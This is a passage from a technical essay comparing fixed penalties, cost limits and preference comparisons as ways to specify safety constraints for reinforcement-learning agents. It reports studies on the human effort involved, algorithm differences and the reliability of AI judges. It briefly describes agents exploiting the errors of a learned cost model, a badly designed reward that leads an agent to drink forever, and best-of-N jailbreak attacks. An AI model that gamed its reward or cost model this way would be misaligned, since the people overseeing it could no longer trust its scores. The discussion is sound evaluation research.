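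| Form | Expert work | Annotator work | Work to repeat for a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Write and debug the reward, define a violation, tune the weight | None | The reward and the weight |
| Cost limit | Write and debug the reward, define the cost, choose the limit | None | The reward, and sometimes the limit |
| Comparisons | Write guidelines, train annotators, check their answers | Compare pairs, and add safety labels if there is a cost limit | Most of the comparisons |

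The reward and the cost constraint both need a definition of a violation, since the penalty weight in the reward multiplies a measure of violations. Software that detects when a robot touches a vase works whether the robot is carrying parcels or laundry. The penalty weight is harder to reuse because it depends on the size of the task reward. Guidelines for annotators can be reused across many tasks, but people have to learn to apply them, and mistakes waste time here too, as they did in the first two weeks of BeaverTails.

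### Timing people who write goals and rewards

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) is a good model for measuring this effort. It compares rewards with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true when the robot finishes, but it does not test cost limits or preference comparisons.

In the main study, 15 people, most of whom had never taken an AI course, watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car carrying a passenger. For each video, they wrote one goal and one reward that should produce the behaviour shown. They wrote the goal by choosing from a list of six or seven facts, and the reward by filling in a table of scores for combinations of facts and actions, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. Software then worked out the best behaviour under each reward and checked whether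 it matched the video.

Rani and colleagues recorded accuracy, time and workload. The workload figures here are scores from 0 to 20 for mental demand, one of six items on a standard questionnaire. Each pair of figures gives goals first and rewards second.

| Study | Correct | Time | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study, 15 people | 17.8% / 46.7% | 82 s / 149 s | 9.4 / 12.7 |
| Changed videos, 5 people | 73.3% / 66.7% | 93 s / 167 s | 9.7 / 10.9 |
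| Simpler reward table, 15 people | 66.7% / 66.7% | 84 s / 120 s | 6.6 / 9.1 |

In the main study, people were much more accurate with rewards than with goals, even though rewards took them longer and felt more demanding. Their most common mistake with goals was to include facts that were true only partway through the video. For example, they listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end. A reward can give points for such an intermediate step, but a goal that includes it may be impossible to achieve.

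Rani and colleagues then changed the videos to show when facts became false, and five new people did the same tasks. Accuracy with goals rose to 73.3 per cent. Goals and rewards then differed by only one specification out of 15, so this follow-up doesn't establish that goals are better, but it shows that a small interface change can remove a large advantage. If a laboratory tested cost limits with a well-designed form and comparisons with a confusing video player, its results might reflect the quality of the two interfaces.

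Goals were quicker to write than rewards in both the main study and the follow-up, but accounting for accuracy reverses the order in the first. Dividing the average time by the share of correct answers gives 7.7 minutes per correct goal and 5.3 minutes per correct reward in the main study. In the follow-up, which used the changed videos, the figures are 2.1 and 4.2 minutes.

The accuracy rule slightly favoured rewards over goals. A reward that allowed several equally good behaviours counted as correct if one of them matched the video, while an incomplete goal counted as wrong. Excluding such rewards would lower the accuracy for rewards in the main study from 46.7 to 37.8 per cent, still about twice the accuracy for goals.

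In the main study, 87 per cent of people found goals easier to specify, even though they got most of them wrong, so asking which form they preferred would have given a different answer. Another 15 people read a finished specification and tried to pick the matching video. They chose correctly 93 per cent of the time for goals and 91 per cent for rewards, so checking someone else's specification was much easier than writing one.

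These tasks were small and involved no chance events. The participants also copied a behaviour they had just seen, whereas a designer has to decide what the robot should do. They never had to train an agent, find out that it misbehaved and rewrite its reward.

### Trial and error by experts

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied people doing this debugging. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had found the practice widespread in published work on self-driving cars and proposed eight sanity checks for reward and cost functions.

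In their main experiment, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour each to train an agent in a small gridworld. The world has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

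The obvious reward, 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, was correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97 per cent of participants wrote a more complicated one. Participants tried an average of 4.1 reward functions, and 53 per cent submitted one that failed to encode the task. Most of the submitted rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but fewer than half also worked when they were in opposite corners.

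One participant gave the agent 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, even though the numbers seem to rank the four situations sensibly. An agent that keeps drinking collects 0.3 points at every step, while a trip to the food risks a series of −1 penalties if the agent becomes thirsty on the way. According to Booth and colleagues, such errors arose mainly because people judged how good each situation was and forgot that the agent would add up the points over time.

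Many participants also fitted their rewards too closely to one learning setup. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, one participant's discarded reward led to about 138,000 steps without hunger in total during training, compared with about 1,000 for the submitted reward.

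Booth and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in a separate computer experiment. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had almost no correlation with the old one. A laboratory that changes its algorithm or settings may therefore have to repeat some of the work of debugging its reward.

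### Halving the time without changing the form

The time designers need can depend heavily on how they organise the work. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to adjust the weights of a reward with sliders until a robot followed a path shown on the screen. In the usual process, the designer looks for one set of weights that works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. In the divide-and-conquer process, the designer sets separate weights for each environment, and software infers a common reward from all of them.

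Ratner and colleagues tested both processes with 30 people on gridworlds and with 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a vase and a person. Across the two studies, divide-and-conquer took 51 per cent less time on average, and the resulting rewards worked better in new environments. The time saving fell to 26 per cent in further tests that varied the environments. The saving was statistically significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

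The participants specified a reward function in both processes, so the form of specification stayed the same while the time roughly halved.

### What a comparison costs

Christiano and colleagues report that contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips of 1 to 2 seconds each. The total time for a task ranged from 30 minutes to 5 hours, mainly because a simulated robot needed 700 comparisons and a video game needed 5,500. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about 5 hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. The estimate uses 2017 prices and excludes the researchers' own time.

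The time a person takes to compare two clips depends on the clips' length. Very short clips save little time because people need a moment to understand what is happening. For longer clips, the time grows roughly in proportion to length. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame, so they used the shortest clips within this proportional range.

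Annotators also have to be available while the agent trains. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, agents sometimes learned bizarre behaviour, such as playing endless rallies in Pong without trying to score. On one robot task, progress was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. Labelling time alone doesn't include the work of coordinating annotators with a training run.

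Some questions take human effort but produce no label. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022), software chose pairs of clips that its reward models disagreed about, but people often couldn't see any difference between the two. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let them skip questions and mixed in more randomly chosen pairs. A laboratory that counts only completed comparisons would miss the time people spent on the pairs they skipped.

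Corrections and demonstrations need to be timed separately. Anand and Saisubramanian's robot uses the effort weights in its query budget to choose what feedback to request, but they assumed these weights and left user studies for later. Corrections, for example, require a person to watch the robot constantly. If their effort weight is set too low, the robot will request too many corrections, and they will look more efficient than they are.

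### A budget for the delivery robot

Suppose a laboratory specifies the delivery robot's task in all three forms and counts the work needed to get one acceptable agent from each. The measured times come from different tasks, so the totals are only illustrative.

Participants in the trial-and-error study tried about four rewards in an hour, including time spent training and watching agents. Since 14 of the 30 submitted a correct reward, the laboratory would need about 2.1 one-hour sessions on average to get one, assuming that it can recognise a correct reward and that each session is equally likely to succeed. Both written forms need this task reward.

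The fixed penalty also needs a weight. Ramirez and colleagues found one in seven training runs by repeatedly halving the range, which adds 1.8 hours at 15 minutes of expert time per run. For the cost limit, the laboratory could train one agent without a limit, to see what costs are typical, and another with the limit, which takes half an hour of expert time. The comparisons take 0.8 hours, for 700 answers at 4 seconds each.

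| Work | Fixed penalty | Cost limit | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward, including failed attempts | 2.1 h | 2.1 h | – |
| Penalty tuning | 1.8 h | – | – |
| Choosing and testing the limit | – | 0.5 h | – |
| Labelling | – | – | 0.8 h |
| Expert total | 3.9 h | 2.6 h | Not timed |
| Annotator total | – | – | 0.8 h |

The studies do not report how long it took to define a violation, write guidelines or check annotators' answers. Adding that time would raise all three totals, probably the total for comparisons most, because the table counts none of the expert work behind the comparisons.

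The budget also includes failed attempts at the written forms but only one attempt at the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues ran each task only once with human answers, so they couldn't measure how often such a run fails. In the video game Qbert, an agent trained on 5,500 human comparisons could not finish the first level. Repeating the labelling once for the delivery robot would double the total annotator time to 1.6 hours.

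Longer clips would change the total hours much more. A 1.5-second clip might show the robot near a vase but not whether it delivers the parcel. If annotators compared whole 12-second runs and their time grew in proportion to clip length, each comparison would take 32 seconds and 700 comparisons would take 6.2 hours. The comparisons would need more hours than either written form, even without the expert work.

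The difference in expert effort between the fixed penalty and the cost limit depends on whether an expert has to watch every run. Software could carry out the seven-run search and report the average number of touches. Booth and colleagues needed 3 to 11 minutes to train each neural-network agent in their gridworld, so seven such runs would take 21 to 77 minutes of computer time and very little expert time. If each run took a day, the search would take a week unless the laboratory ran several agents at once.

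The relative value of expert and annotator hours also matters. An annotator who takes 4 seconds per comparison makes 900 in an hour, so if every hour counts equally, the 2.6 expert hours for the cost limit are worth about 2,300 comparisons. Booth and colleagues paid their experts $40 for an hour, while Rani and colleagues paid their participants $18.50 an hour. At those rates, the 2.6 expert hours cost as much as about 5,100 comparisons. Payments to research participants are not market wages, so a laboratory should use its own rates and publish the hours as well as the cost.

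### The second task and the tenth

Suppose the laboratory wants the same robot to do ten jobs around the same vases, and each job needs a new reward. At the rates in the table, ten fixed penalties would take 39 expert hours. Ten cost limits would take 26 hours, or about 21.5 if the laboratory could use the same limit for every job. That may not work, because a job that requires the robot to work among the vases may be impossible with so few touches.

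Reusing comparisons from earlier tasks can also reduce the number needed for a new one. Hejna and Sadigh first trained a reward model on comparisons from ten earlier robot tasks, then adapted it to new ones. In simulation, this generally matched the performance of an earlier method called PEBBLE with a twentieth of the comparisons. PEBBLE needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer. At 4 seconds each, a person would take 28 hours to make them, while a twentieth of that number, 1,250, would take 1.4 hours.

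The earlier tasks, however, already had rewards written by experts, and software used them to generate the comparisons for the first stage. If each of the ten rewards had taken 2.1 hours to write, the preparation would have taken 21 expert hours, while the reduction in labelling saves about 26 annotator hours on the drawer task alone. The saving would be smaller on easier tasks. Hejna and Sadigh expect training a new reward model from scratch to work better when a new task differs greatly from the earlier ones, and the preparation would then save nothing.

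## Differences in training algorithm, tuning and scoring

Two laboratories could spend the same number of hours on the same specification and still produce robots that behave differently, because the training algorithm and its settings also affect what a robot learns. They could also disagree about which robot is better if they score the results differently.

### The same reward, cost and limit with different algorithms

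Ray and colleagues tested several algorithms on Safety Gym's 18 main environments, giving each constrained algorithm the same reward, cost and limit of 25. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian) roughly kept to the limit and earned on average 24 per cent as much reward as plain PPO, which ignored the cost. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update, earned 78 per cent as much reward as plain PPO, but exceeded the limit by 59 per cent as much as plain PPO did. This contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, although Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers.

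OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, includes a case study of two pairs of algorithms on four tasks, with five random seeds and ten million training steps. The first pair is PPO-Lagrangian and P3O; P3O penalises only the cost above the limit. The second is CPO and PCPO; PCPO first improves the reward and then moves the policy back towards the limit. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which the case study calls "radical", had higher rewards and costs than P3O and PCPO, which it calls "conservative".

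The final results in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* only partly fit this description. They cover 14 tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table lists the average reward, then the average cost, for four of these tasks.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O | CPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,262 / 12.1 | 2,637 / 20.7 | 3,099 / 14.1 | 2,257 / 10.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,946 / 3.4 | 2,118 / 27.6 | 2,786 / 4.7 | 1,678 / 19.1 |
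| Car Goal | 13.3 / 21.7 | −1.1 / 50.6 | 25.5 / 43.3 | 21.6 / 38.4 |
| Point Goal | 13.0 / 25.8 | 1.6 / 31.1 | 20.5 / 28.8 | 18.6 / 23.0 |

P3O earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on 13 of the 14 tasks and had a higher average cost on 11. PCPO earned less reward than CPO on 13 tasks and had a higher average cost on eight.

Both accounts could be right, because the case study covers episodes throughout training and the table covers the agents afterwards. But the case study drops data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which can hide rare high-cost episodes. If 99 episodes cost 20 each and one costs 1,000, the average is 29.8, which exceeds the limit. Removing the worst episode lowers the average to 20. P3O's costs vary a lot (on Car Goal, the standard deviation is 99), so the filter may have made it look safer than it was.

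### How this spread compares with the effect of the specification

PbCRL is a useful point of comparison because it learned its cost from labels, while its oracle received the true cost. The next table shows how much the average return fell after each change.

| Change | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the true cost to PbCRL's learned cost | 10% | 13% | 11% |
| From PPO-Lagrangian to P3O | 28% | 9% | 4% |
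| From CPO to PCPO | 40% | 13% | 9% |

The comparison is rough because the PbCRL tests used a limit of 5 on these tasks and OmniSafe used 25. Still, switching algorithms made about as much difference as replacing the cost function with labels, and much more on HalfCheetah. An experiment that changes both at once, as Lin and Brown's comparison with their oracle did, can't show that the specification caused a gap of this size.

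The same algorithm can produce different results when its settings differ. On Point Goal with a cost limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 13.0 in OmniSafe's own tests. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports a reward of 22.8 at almost the same cost. Its experiments also used OmniSafe, but with different settings and 35 million training steps instead of 10 million.

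Scores also vary between implementations of the same algorithm. In OmniSafe's comparison of three libraries, plain PPO scored 38, 113 and 274 on the same swimming task. For another family of algorithms, according to OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms*, Stable-Baselines3 tailors its settings to each environment, while OmniSafe uses the same settings throughout. A difference between these two libraries could come from the tuning.

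### Who sees the true cost during tuning

Researchers who tune a penalty weight against the intended standard leak information about that standard to the agent. The same happens if they check the true cost when choosing a training limit or deciding when to stop.

The stopping point matters because costs often oscillate. OmniSafe reports large swings for PPO-Lagrangian and much smaller extremes for the version with the kind of PID controller that Stooke and colleagues proposed. If an agent's cost swings between 15 and 35, a researcher who can see the cost will save the agent at 15, while one who has only human comparisons might save it at 35. Spoor and colleagues avoid this choice by averaging over the last 5 per cent of training.

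The limit used in training can also differ from the limit in the specification. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit, since some runs break the specified limit even when the average meets it. This may be sensible, but a researcher who tries several stricter limits and checks the true cost each time is tuning the agent as much as one who tries several penalty weights.

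One way to control this access is to write down the selection rule. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight fixed penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on a subset of its training tasks. It sets a ceiling at the largest tested weight up to which the agent keeps more than 75 per cent of its unpenalised return. The fixed-penalty agent uses whichever tested weight up to the ceiling gives the fewest violations without clearly reducing the return. The agent with an adjustable multiplier uses the ceiling as the multiplier's maximum and step size, so both agents benefit from the same search. The ceiling ranged from 1 in a simple gridworld to 30 on two robot tasks, so a weight chosen in one environment could be far too high in another.

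Even this kind of search may be unavailable when agents learn only from recorded runs. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls an exhaustive search over penalty weights impractical and inconsistent with the offline setting. Testing each candidate in the real environment would mean no longer relying only on recordings. The paper's method instead chooses among a small set of weights during training.

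### How many runs each method gets

Spoor and colleagues compared a fixed weight with two ways of adjusting the multiplier on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using two cost limits for each task. To find the fixed weights, they trained agents with 25 values between 0.1 and 10 and ten seeds per value, or 250 runs per task. For each multiplier method, they used one group of settings and ten runs per limit.

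Trying more settings can make a method look better by chance. If 25 settings are equally good and their results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best result will be about 3.9 points above average, compared with about 2.3 for the best of five. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds removes this advantage.

The extra runs did not help the fixed weight much here. Among agents that met the limit on average, the fixed weight had the highest return in only two of the 16 cases, the standard multiplier in seven and the PID version in six. In the remaining case, Point Goal with a limit of 25, no method met the limit.

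This is weaker evidence against fixed penalties than it looks. Spoor and colleagues chose the weights from smoothed curves, which sometimes missed the target badly. On Point Circle with a limit of 25, the chosen weight produced a cost of only 4.75. They also rescaled the training signals so that reward and cost had equal influence at a weight of 1. The weight was therefore fixed relative to the size of those signals, rather than as a set number of points deducted for each violation.

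The multiplier methods were sensitive too. With a cost limit of 10 on Point Goal, the standard version earned a reward of 6.6 at a cost of 9.1, while the PID version earned 22.3 at a cost of 27.5. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a high starting multiplier or learning rate can lower the reward, while low values can lead to constraint violations. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID configuration, so further tuning might have brought the PID version's cost under the limit.

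### Scoring with a related cost model

In a simulator, researchers can score every agent by its true cost. No true cost is available for language models, so some studies score them with a learned cost model, sometimes the same one used to train them.

Scoring an agent with the same learned cost model used to train it gives it credit for exploiting the model's errors. The learned cost is the true cost plus an error, so an agent that minimises it will favour harmless answers and also harmful ones that the model wrongly scores as harmless. The score counts both as improvements.

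Suppose training amounts to picking the best of ten candidate answers. True costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the cost model's errors have the same standard deviation and are independent of the true costs. One agent picks by the true cost and the other by the learned cost. The table shows how much lower each agent's cost is than that of a random answer, as measured by four scorers.

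| Agent picks by | True cost | Unrelated model | Related model | Same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Learned cost | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 2.18 |

The related model's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the model used in training, which is enough to rank the wrong agent first. A second cost model trained on the same labels could easily have correlated errors, because both models would learn the annotators' mistakes, such as rating long refusals as safer. Training the second model from a different starting point would not remove those mistakes.

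The RePO experiments hint at this problem. The cost model used in training approved a much larger share of the RePO model's responses than GPT-4 did, though the two evaluations used mostly different prompts. A literature search found no study that isolates this effect for a cost model trained on the agent's own labels.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines a similar problem in attacks that try to make a language model answer harmful requests. One attack, best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and selects the answer that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. More attempts also produce more false alarms, where the judge rates a harmless answer as harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. Training a language model against a cost model may lead to the opposite error, where the cost model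 classes a harmful answer as harmless.

### AI judges and human raters

An AI judge, a language model that evaluates other models' answers, can provide a more independent score. Researchers usually measure how well it agrees with people using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. If two judges each call 90 per cent of answers safe at random, they agree 82 per cent of the time, but kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

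Some recent results show good agreement between AI judges and people. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), an AI judge and native speakers had a kappa of 0.81 to 0.84 on safe-or-unsafe judgements in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compares the majority vote of five AI judges with that of three people on responses to audio and video prompts. Kappa was 0.78 on whether a response was harmful. The people had a kappa of 0.84 with one another across all the questions in that test, so some disagreement probably comes from ambiguous cases.

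Agreement was lower in other tests. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and human annotators on 3,000 responses, with separate labels for refusals and ambiguous answers. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI judge and two experts evaluated mental health counselling and agreed on 78 to 87 per cent of responses, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The judge flagged at least 91 per cent of the responses the experts considered harmful, which suggests that it also flagged many that they accepted.

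The lowest figures come from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where AI judges did only slightly better than chance. People labelled 6,642 answers to harmful requests, and another AI judge had already flagged every answer. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 harmful (the percentages printed beside these counts appear to be swapped). Using only flagged answers removes the obvious refusals, so the judges would probably do better on ordinary answers. Still, the result shows that a high kappa on an easy sample may not carry over to a hard one.

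Adding more judges may not help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found requests where the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Judges may also apply different standards. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI judges with one another using Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Alpha was 0.60 for English responses to requests involving violence and similar harms. For regulated advice and automated decisions, it was −0.04, even though the judges gave the same verdict 74 per cent of the time. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, called most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The others applied a looser standard. More data would not settle which standard is right.

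These errors matter most when they affect one form of specification more than another. Suppose agent A gives harmful answers 5 per cent of the time and agent B 15 per cent. A judge that catches 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 20 per cent of harmless ones would report 23.5 per cent for A and 30.5 per cent for B. The gap shrinks, but the order is right. If B writes in a style that halves the judge's false alarms, its reported rate falls to 22 per cent and B looks safer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy depended on which model wrote the answer, so this could happen in practice.

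A laboratory can check for this by having people label a random sample of answers from every agent, including answers that the AI judge rated safe. The raters should apply the intended standard without knowing which agent wrote each answer. They should not be the annotators whose labels trained one of the agents, because that agent would then get credit for learning their personal habits.

### One weighted score or a reward–cost curve

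Even with a perfect measure of cost, the laboratory has to decide how to weigh it against reward. Spoor and colleagues' Point Goal results with a cost limit of 10 show how much this decision matters.

| Training | Return | Cost | Return − 0.5 × cost | Return − cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 5.8 | 8.5 | 1.6 | −2.7 |
| Standard multiplier | 6.6 | 9.1 | 2.1 | −2.4 |
| PID multiplier | 22.3 | 27.5 | 8.6 | −5.1 |

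The PID agent ranks first if each unit of cost subtracts half a point from the score and last if it subtracts a whole point, but its cost exceeds the limit, which disqualifies it in both cases.

Reporting only a weighted score tends to favour a fixed penalty, because an agent trained with the same weight maximises that score. An agent trained with a limit gives up reward to meet a requirement the score leaves out. Some good policies, like the third route in the earlier two-route example, can never get the highest weighted score. A score based on one limit has the opposite bias, as the Arena experiment showed.

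The laboratory can compare the forms without choosing a single weight or limit by plotting a reward–cost curve for each. It trains agents at several points on the trade-off and plots each agent's true return against its true cost. It varies the weight for the fixed penalty and the limit for the constraint. For preference comparisons, it can vary how heavily a simulated annotator penalises violations, or move the zero point of a learned cost. If one form's curve is higher at every cost, that form gives the better trade-off whatever the designer's priorities are. If the curves cross, the better form depends on how much cost the designer will accept.

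The curves also show which limits make a useful test. On Point Circle, Spoor and colleagues found that return rises steeply until the cost reaches about 20 and then levels off. A test with a limit of 25 would therefore be a poor guide to how an agent copes with a limit of 10. They recommend testing several limits, such as 15 and 40 for Point Goal and 20 and 150 for Point Circle.

The shape of a curve can also reveal poor training. The best achievable curve can't get steeper as cost rises, because an agent could choose at random between two trained policies at the start of each run, and its average results would lie on the straight line between theirs. On the Hopper task, however, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. This suggests that some agents in the middle fell short of what was possible, or that the smoothing distorted the curve.

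Each form should get the same number of settings and seeds. The plot should also show how much individual runs vary. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the fixed-weight agents had an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so the average is a poor guide to any single agent.

A curve doesn't show how easily a designer can reach a chosen point on it. The laboratory should also report the gap between the cost the designer asked for and the cost the agent incurred, along with the number of runs needed to reach the point.
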